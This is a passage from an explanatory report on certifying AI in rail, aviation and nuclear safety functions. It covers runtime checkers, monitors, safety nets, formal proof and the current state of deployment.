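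That assumption is doubtful for a person, the obstacle that matters most. Suppose the camera is 3 metres above the rails, and an adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands midway between them, 100 metres ahead. The person hides the ground behind them out to about 230 metres from the camera, but the hidden strip is at most 1.15 metres wide, so both rails stay visible. This holds at any distance, because the strip gets longer but no wider as the person gets further away. A controller that examines only the two lines could therefore accept a path that runs through the person. It would reject a path blocked by a car or a fallen tree, which would hide at least one rail.

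A second test could check whether the space between the rails is empty, for example with a laser scanner. Henon describes the prototype as a proof of concept and says that a real system would combine several kinds of sensor. Lines with several tracks need further rules because the neighbouring track also has rails 1,435 mm apart.

Henon does not report how often the controller accepts obstructed paths or rejects free ones. In *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs*, Lecomte (2025) calls the work ongoing and says it does not address the full certification process. According to CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025), the UIC was to publish a recommendation based on the method.

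### What a checker does to the error rate

An invented example shows how much a checker could achieve. Suppose an AI wrongly reports a clear track in 1 of every 1,000 cases in which there is an obstacle, and a checker passes 1 in 10,000 of these wrong reports. The share of obstacles for which the train receives a wrong report is then

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 10⁻⁷

If an obstacle appears once every 10,000 hours, the AI alone would have a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. With the checker, the rate would fall to 10⁻¹¹, far below the maximum SIL 4 allows.

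The calculation is only valid if the figure of 1 in 10,000 applies to the errors this AI makes. A checker might pass 1 in 10,000 randomly chosen wrong paths but 1 in 10 of the AI's own wrong paths, because those tend to look like track. The train would then receive a wrong report for 1 obstacle in 10,000, a thousand times as many as calculated.

To show with 95% confidence that the checker passes no more than 1 in 10,000 of the AI's errors, engineers need about 30,000 of those errors, and the checker must reject them all. The AI makes one error per 1,000 obstacles, so collecting that many would take about 30 million obstacles. Testing the AI and the checker together against a limit of one undetected error per 10 million obstacles (10⁻⁷) would take the same number. Dividing the system in two therefore saves no testing by itself, and a more accurate AI makes the checker harder to test because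 the AI's errors are rarer.

CLEARSY's approach avoids this by not relying on the network for safety. If the controller is safe for every path a network could propose, engineers need to know only how often a real obstacle leaves an acceptable pair of rails in view. Suppose this happens with 1 obstacle in 10,000. At one obstacle every 10,000 hours, the hazard rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour, at the edge of the SIL 4 range, even if the network always proposes the worst possible path. Engineers could support the 1 in 10,000 share by testing about 30,000 staged obstacles of realistic kinds. Judging by the case of the standing adult, the true share could be much higher for the present controller.

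The checker also rejects some good outputs, and passengers would notice if the train braked each time. If the checker receives ten good outputs a second and rejects 2% of them, it makes one false rejection every five seconds on average. But the train doesn't have to brake for each one. If the controller has just verified 800 metres of free track, a train at 100 km/h that needs 500 metres to stop can continue for more than ten seconds before braking. Isolated rejections therefore barely affect the journey, although nothing checks during those seconds whether someone has stepped onto the track.

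Real rejections probably come in clusters, because snow that covers the rails in one picture covers them in the next. If the 2% came in unbroken stretches, a train in continuous service would stand still for almost half an hour a day. An assessor of availability should therefore ask how long rejections last as well as how many there are.

A short verified distance can also slow the train instead of stopping it. The train may run at any speed v for which

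v × t + v²/(2a) ≤ verified distance

where t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. With a delay of one second, a deceleration of 0.77 metres per second squared and 200 metres of verified track, the limit is about 60 km/h. A controller that cannot see far would be more useful in a shunting yard than on a main line.

### A checker measured on a network's own errors

The KI-LOK project in Germany has measured how well a checker handled the errors of the networks it was meant to check. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, the network detects three kinds of shunting sign that look alike, one of which means stop while the other two permit movement. All three show two semicircles, which are roughly level on the stop sign and turned to 45 or 90 degrees on the others.

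The checker cuts the sign out of the picture and traces the outlines in it, then looks for two outlines of similar size that point in the same direction, do not overlap and have the angle expected for the sign the network reported. If it finds no such pair, it rejects the detection. The check takes about 0.7 milliseconds, while the network takes 2 to 8.

The researchers tested three sizes of network on 28,283 artificial images containing 43,638 signs.

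| Network | False detections without checker | False detections with checker | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 15% |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 15% |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 10% |

The checker passed 5 of 14,086 false detections, or about 1 in 2,800. This is a strong result for a few rules about outlines, but the researchers could measure it only because the networks made thousands of errors. The figure is still uncertain because the researchers made the images by pasting altered copies of a few sign photographs onto pictures taken from trains, and they ran all three networks on the same images. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* also describes the program as a prototype not yet verified against its specification.

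One of the errors the checker missed was an image that met every rule but did not contain the sign. A stricter limit on the angle would have caught it, but would also have rejected more real signs. Designers therefore choose the balance between missed errors and lost availability when they set the tolerances, and a safety case should justify the values they choose.

The checker cannot recover signs that the network misses, and the three networks found only 52 to 61% of the signs even before the checker removed any.

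### When a rejection is dangerous

Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) later simulated the same application in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, with poor results. They let a real network and the real checker steer a simulated train through a shunting yard. They also tried a second safeguard, a safety shield that held a map of all the signals. The shield stopped the train if it reached a signal on the map and the network had detected nothing, and it ignored detections where the map showed no signal.

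They ran each combination 500 times. The table gives the share of runs without a dangerous situation, and the distance travelled in the simulation's own units.

| Safety shield | Checker | Safe runs | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6.4 |
| No | Yes | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 63.0% | 216.8 |

Without the checker or the shield, every run was safe but useless, because the network soon reported a nonexistent stop signal and the train never moved on. The checker eliminated every false detection, but adding it to the shield reduced the share of safe runs from 82.8% to 63.0%.

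Gruteser and colleagues traced the cause by replaying individual runs. The network first correctly read a signal that permitted movement, which satisfied the shield. When the signal changed to stop, the network read that correctly too, but the checker rejected the reading, so the train passed the stop signal.

When the team exempted stop signals from checking, the train was safe in 80.4% of runs. With 500 runs each, the difference from 82.8% could be chance, but the improvement over 63.0% is far too large to be chance. A designer should therefore check only outputs that permit something, such as "proceed" or "the track is free", and let outputs that require caution through unchecked. CLEARSY's controller follows this rule because a rejected path becomes a free distance of zero.

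Even the best combination that let the train move was dangerous in about one run in six, because the network still missed signals and the shield did not catch every case.

When the checker rejects the model's output, the system must also be able to reach a safe state. A train can usually stop, although stopping in a tunnel during a fire is dangerous. A reactor can shut down within seconds, but its fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7% of full power, so the cooling must keep working. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its checker needs a fallback that can keep it flying.

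### Runtime assurance in flight

Aviation engineers use the term runtime assurance for a design in which a monitor watches a complex controller and can switch to a simpler, trusted one. The monitor only has to check that the trusted controller could still rescue the aircraft a moment later, and it switches if that is about to become false. It does not have to judge whether the complex controller's command is the best one.

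The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014, after flight tests with NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System constantly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

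The complex controller in this case is a human pilot, so the record is not direct evidence about neural networks. It does show that engineers can build a monitor without modelling what it monitors, since nobody had to specify how pilots think. *Flight Test of a Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Run-Time Assurance* (2022) describes a test in which Darren Cofer and colleagues flew a neural network inside such an architecture.

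It is difficult to time a monitor's intervention so that it saves the aircraft without interrupting low flying that the pilot has under control. To avoid such interruptions, the designers of the F-16 system made it wait until almost the last moment, which they could do because they knew precisely how an F-16 climbs and where the ground is. Timing is harder for a monitor that prevents collisions with other aircraft, because the other aircraft may turn.

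### Neural networks backed by a table

With ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, engineers can check a network's answers before the flight. Once a second, the system uses the other aircraft's distance and direction, both aircraft's speeds and a few other values to look up what to do in a set of tables. For horizontal avoidance, the tables have five possible answers: no manoeuvre, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers calculated the tables in advance, and the aviation standard for the system includes them.

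The tables take up about 4 gigabytes, too much for most aircraft computers. *Policy Compression* showed in 2016 that a neural network could approximate them using a thousandth of the memory. The network outperformed the tables across 1.5 million simulated encounters.

But the network's mistakes are concentrated where they do most harm. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five widely used networks with the tables, one state at a time. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of the states that required no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70% of those that required a turn. The average agreement looks good because most states require no manoeuvre.

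Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the networks but added the missing parts of the table. They divided the possible encounters into small boxes, such as all encounters in which the other aircraft is within a narrow range of distances, directions and headings. For each box, a verification program calculated every answer the network could give inside it. If the table allowed all these answers, the network could handle the box. Otherwise the team stored the table's answers for that box in what they called a safety net.

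In flight, a short piece of conventional code checks whether the current encounter lies in a stored box. If so, the system uses the table; otherwise, it uses the network. The result resembles a hybrid predictor, except that engineers have verified the answers in every region where the system relies on the network.

Verification took days even for a small part of the problem, in which both aircraft flew at fixed speeds and were already at the same height. This part had 304,000 boxes. A fast method settled most of them in about a quarter of an hour, but slower exact methods took two to three days for the rest. The networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time, so the stored part took up well under a megabyte, compared with at least 122 megabytes for the networks.

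In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) from the German Aerospace Center used two simplified public versions of the system, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. They ran the networks on every point in the tables and stored each point where a network gave the wrong answer.

| Version | Points the networks got right | Networks | Stored table | Total |
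|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB | 4.8 MiB |
| Climbing or descending | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

Both totals would fit into a flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory. An answer took less than 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation, and the system allows one second. Every answer at a table point is correct by construction, so a worse network would make the stored table larger without making the system less safe. Network errors reduce availability in CLEARSY's prototype, but this system never has to stop because it has a correct answer to fall back on.

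The guarantee covers only the points in the table. When an encounter falls between points, the software uses the nearest one, while the original method blends the values of neighbouring points, so the two could give different advice near the boundary between a left turn and a right turn. Christensen and colleagues leave to future work a guarantee for whole regions, like the one Damour and colleagues computed for their boxes. The public versions are also much smaller than the real system. At full size, each turning table would have about 10,000 times as many points, so the reported memory figures are a poor guide to what a certified product would need.

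Boniol and colleagues question whether the neural network is needed. They converted each 944-megabyte table into a decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the encounter that stores identical branches only once. The diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes and give the same answer as the table for every state, without a neural network or safety net. On four small embedded computers, the diagrams took about 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 70 to 510 for the neural networks.

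An engineer could trace each answer by hand, because it follows from at most 30 yes-or-no questions per possible advisory. Nobody could read a whole diagram, since the largest starting table needed more than 480,000 nodes. The diagrams also keep only the final answer and drop the scores behind it, and the system needs those scores when several aircraft are nearby. For a single intruder, though, an exact conventional method uses less memory, runs faster and is simpler than the combination of AI and checker.

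The diagrams also revealed a problem with the tables. Researchers had earlier proved ten sensible properties for some of the neural networks, such as issuing no alert when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Boniol and colleagues tested these properties on the tables and found that four of them failed for at least one table. A network could therefore satisfy a property that its reference table violates. A safety net would force the network back into agreement with the table even in states where the table might be wrong, and any checker that relies on a reference in this way has the same limitation.

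This approach requires a correct answer for every possible input. Engineers have these answers for ACAS Xu because they calculated the tables from a model of two aircraft. Nobody has a table of all possible pictures of a railway line, so CLEARSY has to check a physical property instead.

### Monitors for a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants would use AI for more varied tasks. The safety consultancy Adelard wrote *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR. The report distinguishes monitors by what they observe. An environment monitor checks the AI's inputs, a health monitor checks its internal state, and a behaviour monitor checks its outputs.

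Environment monitors are meant to keep the AI within its operational design domain. A temperature range is easy to check, but a condition such as "adequate lighting" is hard because a program has to judge it from the picture. Learned detectors for unfamiliar inputs make errors too, so Adelard advises against relying on them heavily. Operators can instead choose a narrower domain that a simple program can check, or change the surroundings, for instance by installing lamps and a light meter.

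Health monitors usually rely on a confidence value, which EASA also asks for in its objectives. Adelard regards such values as approximations at best, and warns against treating them as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations. A network that reports 99% confidence may be wrong much more often than once in 100 cases. The value also comes from the component that the monitor supervises, so a fault there may corrupt both the output and the confidence value.

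Behaviour monitors are most similar to the safety checkers in the railway and aviation examples. The simplest kind keeps an output within fixed limits, like the bounded correction to a braking equation. Suppose an AI adjusts the flow of cooling water to save energy, and engineers have shown that any flow between 95% and 105% of the normal value is safe. If a monitor keeps the flow within that range, the AI cannot cause a hazard by changing it.

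Adelard points out that such a demonstration would be equally valid if a random number generator replaced the AI. It shows that the AI is harmless, but the operator still has to show that the AI is useful. Tighter limits make it less useful. If the most efficient flow on a cold day were 108%, the monitor's limits would prevent part of the saving. Wider limits would recover it, but engineers would then have to prove that the plant is safe over a larger range, and that proof quickly becomes difficult when several settings interact.

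Adelard also doubts that a conventional program could usually determine the correct output, because the operator would then use that program instead of the AI. This objection is sound for a checker that recomputes the answer, but not when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, which Henon regards as the condition for the method to work. In Adelard's own example, the operator first tries a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the plant. The AI may fail most of the time, provided the simulation can be used to identify a good plan. The safety argument then depends on the simulation, so engineers have to validate it for the unusual states that an AI might propose.

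When a monitor intervenes, Adelard expects a person to take over in most cases, because a conventional backup for the AI's task seldom exists. Handing over to a person is slower and less certain than switching to a table or braking automatically, and the person may have had little to do for hours. A plant that needs a response within seconds could not depend on this handover.

Reactors already have a conventional behaviour monitor, the protection system that shuts the reactor down when pressure, temperature or power exceeds a limit. This system can fail, so the quality of an AI controller working within those limits still affects safety unless engineers can show that the protection system is good enough for the worst behaviour the AI could produce. Suppose the system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the plant needs it once a year, the expected number of dangerous failures is 10⁻⁴ per year.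 An erratic AI that caused ten demands a year would raise this to 10⁻³ and shut the plant down nine more times each year.

### Whether AI can make checkers cheaper to verify

If the whole safety argument depends on a checker, the checker has to be correct. CLEARSY's is a candidate for mathematical proof because it is short and precisely specified. Lecomte reports that the company developed it with the B method. Engineers using B first describe in logic what the program must do, then refine the description in steps until it becomes code. At each step, a tool generates statements that must be true if the step is correct. Software proves most of them, and specialists prove the rest by hand.

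Railways have long used formal proof to check safety software. The driverless line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 with about 86,000 lines of safety software developed in B, a formal method, and the developers found no bugs in it after completing the proofs. But such proofs take a lot of work. The best-known example outside railways is the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years, including tool development, according to Gerwin Klein and colleagues in *seL4* (2009).

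Language models can now write long proofs that a computer checks, which could remove much of that labour. This also puts a safety checker around an AI, because the model proposes a proof and a small, well-tested program accepts it only if every step follows. A model that fails nine times in ten wastes computing time, but it cannot get a false proof accepted unless the checking program has a bug. If the model finds no valid proof, nobody installs the software, which is the safe outcome.

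*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) sets out a blueprint for adding language models to a process that checks data for ETCS, the European train control system, against rules written in B. However, checking data is different from proving a controller correct, and it is hard to find published evidence of how much AI-written proofs save on a railway or aviation checker. AI would probably make the proofs themselves less expensive, but engineers would still have to satisfy an assessor that the specification is right and the proof tools are reliable.

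Some checkers need neither an elaborate proof nor a specialist, because they have few enough inputs for a computer to try them all. Boniol and colleagues generated about 1.5 million lines of code from their decision diagrams and compared the code's answers with every entry in the tables, each of which has nearly 90 million states.

For the CLEARSY controller, proofs that take less work would help with two of Henon's four claims, that the formulas are right and that the code implements them. The claim about the hardware needs separate evidence. The remaining claim, that the track is free when two rails are visible, is about the physical world, so the engineers would have to test it by placing people, suitcases and branches between real rails.

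## What deployments and practitioners report

Most of the designs described so far are prototypes. In September 2026, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote that railways apply AI only to functions that are not safety-critical. The same is true of the best-known projects in aviation and nuclear power. AI already gives people warnings and advice in all three industries, but it controls vehicles only in trials, where a person or conventional equipment can intervene.

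| Sector | Function | Stage | What limits the harm if the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Finding wheel defects in photographs | Production-grade | Ordinary inspections |
| Rail | Detecting obstacles on a commuter line | Trial | The system does not control the train |
| Aviation | Proposing routes to airline dispatchers | In use | The dispatcher can refuse |
| Aviation | Spotting other aircraft with cameras | Seeking approval | The pilot still looks out |
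| Nuclear | Warning of failing pumps | In use | The conventional protection system |
| Nuclear | Controlling an accelerator-driven reactor's beam | Planned | The chain reaction dies out without the beam |

### Railways

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues mention production-grade models that recognise lineside signals or find defects in photographs of wheels. Engineers use post-hoc explanations to examine both kinds of model.

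A damaged wheel can derail a train, so "not safety-critical" must describe the model's role rather than the wheel. While ordinary inspections continue, a defect that the model misses is no more dangerous than it would be without the model. Missed defects would become more dangerous if the operator inspected wheels less often because of the model.

In *Certifying AI in Safety-Critical Systems*, a conference talk on rail automation, Lauthier (2026) lists collision avoidance and broken-rail detection among the safety-critical functions that AI is improving, which appears to conflict with Alstom's view. But Lauthier also calls AI "exceptionally difficult to certify" to SIL 3 or 4 without extensive additional controls, and suggests giving it an advisory role under a certified system. For example, an AI could advise the driver when to accelerate and brake, while a conventional SIL 4 train protection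 system brakes if the train exceeds its permitted speed.

As with a safety checker, the AI can then stay opaque. However, the protection system covers only signals and speed limits. It cannot stop the train for a person on the track, so this approach does not enable driverless operation on an open line.

### The safe.trAIn detector

The safe.trAIn project, which developed the track detector described at the start, ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, sets a target for the whole detection system to miss at most 1% of dangerous obstacles. The project classed this target as SIL 2 because a regional train meets such an obstacle less than once a year.

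With exactly one obstacle a year, a detector that missed 1% of obstacles would give a hazard rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is roughly ten times the limit that Gleirscher and colleagues chose for a freight train, so engineers still disagree about how good a detector has to be. The looser target, a 1% miss rate, is much easier to test, since detecting about 300 independent, realistic obstacles without a miss would support it with 95% confidence.

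The system combines several sensors and detection methods, some of which don't use AI. Its designers arranged these into separate paths, including one built for performance and one for explainability. The paths can examine the same scene, unlike the two models in a hybrid predictor, and another program combines their results.

One of the project's person detectors is a radial basis function network, which has only three layers. In its usual form, it compares an input with stored reference points and adds up the similarities:

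score = Σ wₖ × e^(−dₖ²/2σ²)

Here dₖ is the distance from the input to reference point k, wₖ is that point's weight, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. An engineer can see which reference points contributed most to a detection, but this explains little when the inputs mean nothing to a person, as with raw pixels.

Meller and colleagues combine the detectors with both "or" logic, in which one detection is enough, and "and" logic, which requires several. Suppose two detectors each independently miss 5% of obstacles and raise false alarms in 1% of clear scenes. With "or" logic, the pair misses 0.25% of obstacles but raises false alarms in about 2% of clear scenes. With "and" logic, false alarms fall to 0.01%, but misses rise to almost 10%. An explainable path added with "or" logic can therefore make the train brake but cannot cancel another detector's warning.

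For the opaque detectors, the project turned heat maps into a score. Software keeps only the strongest part of the map and compares it with the labelled outline of the object:

score = area in both / area in either

If the map highlights 3,000 pixels, the person covers 4,000, and 2,000 are in both, the score is 2,000/5,000, or 0.4. The score is less useful for distant people. A person 10 pixels wide and 25 tall covers 250 pixels, while one cell of a Grad-CAM map can cover 1,024. In that case, the score could be no higher than about 0.24, even if the network responded only to the person.

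Meller and colleagues consider it unrealistic to explain the whole system end to end, and ask only for suitable explanations of each component. These explanations are one of five parts of the safety argument, alongside the development process, redundancy, testing and monitoring in service. Experts from the TÜV testing organisations found the general approach plausible, with reservations because the system was a prototype. They were assessing how engineers could demonstrate safety, not approving the detector.

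Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report which parts of the argument remained open. The project had drawn up a list of 22 AI safety concerns. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, existing methods can deal sufficiently with a lack of explainability. But the project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four other concerns:

- differences between artificial and real images
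- unreliable behaviour in rare situations
- uncertainty in the model's output
- changes in the data after the train enters service

They dismissed one further concern, that the meaning of "obstacle" might change, on the grounds that humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime.

Their view of explainability is generous, since some explanation methods do poorly in tests of faithfulness. A more transparent detector alone would not have solved the four open problems. A short rule tested only on artificial images may also fail on real ones.

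Meller and colleagues describe an architecture that estimates uncertainty in the sensor readings and passes it on to the final decision, but Zeller and Schnitzer say the project did not address uncertainty. Both accounts could be right if the engineers designed the calculation but never showed that its results were reliable.

### From the main line to the depot

AutomatedTrain, a German project that ran from July 2023 to September 2026, had an easier task. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) describes a Siemens train that prepares itself for service and runs driverless from a siding to a platform at no more than 40 km/h. At the braking rate used earlier, it could stop from that speed in about 80 metres, compared with 500 metres from 100 km/h, so its detection system needs a much shorter range.

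The train compares the objects it detects with a digital map so it does not mistake a signal post for an obstacle. It can then sound the horn, brake or inform the control centre. On a second train, on the Stuttgart commuter network, Bosch's detection system ran in shadow mode, processing real sensor data without controlling the train.

Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that the project demonstrated driverless running "on an open rail network". According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, however, the driverless journeys took place at a test centre, and the system on the public network only observed.

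TÜV Süd assessed the project's work on only the first five phases of the railway life cycle, which end with the requirements and architecture, before detailed design begins. A separate safety platform controls braking and brings the train to a safe state after a malfunction. This protects against a failed computer, but a detector can miss a person even when all its equipment is working normally. Siemens describes the project as groundwork for later approval.

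*RemODtrAIn project launch*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a project that returns control to a person, who drives trains remotely in depots with AI obstacle detection as support. DLR will compare simulated radar data with real measurements to find out whether the simulation is realistic enough for validation, which was one of safe.trAIn's open problems. Tests on the vehicle are due in 2028. Less depends on the AI in this design, but the remote driver will need enough information to judge its warnings.

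### The SAFEXPLAIN demonstrators

SAFEXPLAIN, a European project that ran from 2022 to 2025, developed demonstrators for trains, cars and spacecraft. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* covers its first 18 months, to March 2024. By then the partners had moved all three demonstrators onto the NVIDIA Orin, a computer for embedded AI. They had also built a separate example with most of the parts the demonstrators share.

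The partners designed different architectures according to how heavily safety depends on the AI. The AI may simply add information, intervene in how the system manages safety, or perform the safety function itself.

Despite the project's name, much of the work concerned whether to trust an output rather than why the model produced it. One check flags inputs that differ from everything in the training data, such as a dog shown to a network that has learned to recognise only people. Another looks for inputs that resemble the training data but on which the model is still unreliable. The software also flags images that contain too little information, such as those in which objects overlap. EASA likewise counts such checks as explainability.

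The team also worked on timing, because programs running on the same computer can delay one another. By March 2024 the partners had found suitable settings for the Orin and were preparing methods to guarantee response times.

CORDIS reports that unnamed "relevant entities" had assessed the development process positively. It gives no detection rates, false alarm rates or response times for this period. The demonstrators already ran on embedded hardware, but this is not yet evidence that the architectures made them safer.

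### Aviation

Airlines use AI mainly where a person makes the final decision. Since 2021, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines have used a program called Flyways, which proposes routes based on weather and traffic. The dispatcher can reject any proposal, and the crew and air traffic control keep their usual responsibilities.

Airbus tested AI in a more critical role in its ATTOL project, which ended in 2020. An A350 taxied, took off and landed automatically with the help of image recognition. The company reported more than 500 flights, but about 450 of them only collected video. Six flights tested the automatic functions, each with five take-offs and landings. Even if all 30 landings succeeded, they would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 10 landings. The project showed that such landings are possible, but not that they are safe enough for passengers.

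The Swiss company Daedalean tried to get a neural network certified. In 2020 it published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* with EASA, using a camera-based landing aid as the example. The study focused on data quality, the training process and how well the network would perform on new images. It left the role of explainability to a second study in 2021, which also covered detecting other aircraft.

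Daedalean and the avionics company Avidyne then developed PilotEye, which finds nearby aircraft in camera images and shows them to the pilot. They sought certification in the United States and Europe but had announced no approval by early 2025. PilotEye is easier to justify than an automatic landing system because it only advises the pilot. If it misses an aircraft, the pilot may still see it, as long as they haven't started looking outside less often.

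Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, uses conventional software to land a light aircraft if the pilot becomes incapacitated. It relies on satellite navigation and stored terrain and airport data rather than a neural network that recognises runways. A manufacturer may therefore leave out AI because it has a simpler solution, not because the AI is opaque.

Learned models have gone furthest in military research. In 2022 and 2023, the US Air Force and DARPA let them fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, and some flights included simulated dogfights with a crewed fighter. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time. These flights can proceed without an explanation of the model because trained people accept and supervise the risk, which airline passengers cannot do.

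### Nuclear power

For decades, nuclear operators have used learned models to monitor equipment. In the 1990s, Argonne National Laboratory in the United States developed a method that compares current sensor readings with similar past states of the plant. For example, if a pump bearing was at about 62°C in past states with the same load and water temperature but is now at 68°C, the software warns the engineers. The difference between the expected and measured values shows them where to look, so the method provides a useful explanation without a separate tool. The conventional protection system continues to work whether or not the warning is right.

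Newer uses of AI involve searching and drafting documents. Staff at the Diablo Canyon plant in California use generative AI to search plant records. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes a toolkit from Microsoft and NVIDIA that drafts licensing documents and looks for gaps in them. Reviewers can check a draft without knowing how the model wrote it, but a missing hazard is harder to notice than a wrong statement.

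China has announced a much broader plan, "AI for ADANES", to use AI in a type of reactor called the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). Zaremba mistakenly describes ADANES itself as an AI system. The Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) sets out five layers, from shared data through physics-based models and control to cooperating AI agents and "continuous evolution". 第一财经's *加速器驱动先进核能系统智能解决方案发布* (2026) lists four groups of uses: fast simulation, control that keeps the beam stable, early warning of faults, and digital assessment of nuclear safety.

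The reactor itself provides an important safeguard. An accelerator fires protons at a target, which releases neutrons into the reactor. The reactor is subcritical, so its chain reaction cannot continue without them. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before, a single neutron from the target leads to a total of

1/(1 − k)

neutrons, counting itself. With k at 0.97, for example, the total is about 33. 叶 and 刁 (2026), in *给核燃料发掘“新矿藏”，让核废料重新发电*, report that the chain reaction ends when the beam stops, and that air cooling can remove the remaining heat even without electricity.

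An AI controlling the beam could still do harm while the beam is on. Doubling the beam would eventually double the reactor's power if k stayed the same. If k rose from 0.97 to 0.98, the same beam would produce about 50 neutrons instead of 33, raising the power by half. Engineers would therefore need conventional limits on the beam and a reliable way to switch it off. Much of the safety argument could then rest on physics instead of an explanation of the AI.

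孙 and 郑 (2026), in *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发*, report that a Chinese road map for AI in nuclear energy has resolved the conflict between uncontrollable black-box AI and the industry's zero tolerance for failure. This is premature because, according to 叶 and 刁, the test facility is still under construction and due for completion in 2028, so nobody has tried the road map on a working ADANES reactor. The road map combines data with physical models and expert knowledge, but a model that includes physical laws can still be opaque. It also includes continued learning, whereas Lauthier, like EASA, wants models frozen before they go into service.

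### What practitioners say about explanation

Researchers in two studies interviewed people in industry about explainability. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), by Decker, Gross and colleagues, draws on interviews with 36 people from Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. The sample included data scientists, managers and safety engineers, but only two certification engineers.

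The interviewees disagreed about what certification would require. Some favoured testing the model on hidden data held by the certification authority, which would not need to understand how the model worked. Others expected authorities to insist that developers understand their models in depth. Hidden tests would prevent a developer from fitting the model to the test cases, but only if the authority replaced the data regularly, because a developer who submitted many versions could gradually learn what the test contained.

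Interviewees thought explanation methods were useful for finding errors and supporting audits. But Decker and colleagues concluded that safety engineers did not yet know about these methods, and that the methods cannot establish a safety claim alone. Explanation is likewise only one of five parts of the safe.trAIn argument. The two sources are not independent, because Schnitzer worked on both the interview study and safe.trAIn.

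Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, interviewed ten software requirements engineers from fields including aerospace, cars, medical devices and energy. The engineers had used AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams, so the study concerns AI used in office work rather than AI embedded in the systems being designed.

Nine of the ten complained of opaque results. An engineer from the car industry described diagrams that left out interactions between the brakes and the central controller, with no indication that anything was missing. Another, from the energy sector, said their team did not show AI-generated diagrams to outsiders because it could not explain them. Some teams spent weeks checking results by hand, which used up much of the time they had hoped to save.

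Three of the ten had stopped using the tools, but Shah and colleagues recruited a small convenience sample through LinkedIn, so this proportion can't be generalized to all engineers. Opacity is also hard to separate from poor quality in these accounts. A diagram that omits a brake connection is wrong however well the tool explains it. The engineers wanted, among other things, links from each part of a diagram to the requirement behind it, which would help them find such omissions. These links would be close to the traceability that safety standards already require of conventional software.

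### Why AI stays out of safety functions

The lack of AI in safety functions is weak evidence that opacity keeps it out. Meller and colleagues point to the absence of standards and established procedures for developing and assessing AI-based obstacle detection. Lauthier adds that commercial machine-learning tools lack the qualification required for safety-critical software, and that certified railway computers do not yet support AI. These obstacles would also affect a learned decision tree, though probably less than they would affect a large neural network.

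Cost could also keep even a perfectly transparent model out of service. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that if engineers have to retrain a model because conditions change, they also have to revise its operational design domain, which is expensive and slow. A manufacturer may also decide that liability for one serious accident outweighs the savings from automation.

If opacity were the main barrier, railways might be expected to use transparent learned models in safety functions already. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite only the 1991 interlocking system, whose rules did not have to come from training data. This evidence against opacity as the main barrier is not decisive, because transparent models do worst at obstacle detection, the safety function that most needs machine learning.

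The published record is also biased towards successes. Siemens wrote the final report on its own part of safe.trAIn, and the AutomatedTrain partners presented their results at a trade fair. A company that abandons a certification attempt has little reason to explain why, so the public may never learn whether the model was too opaque, too inaccurate or too expensive to assess.
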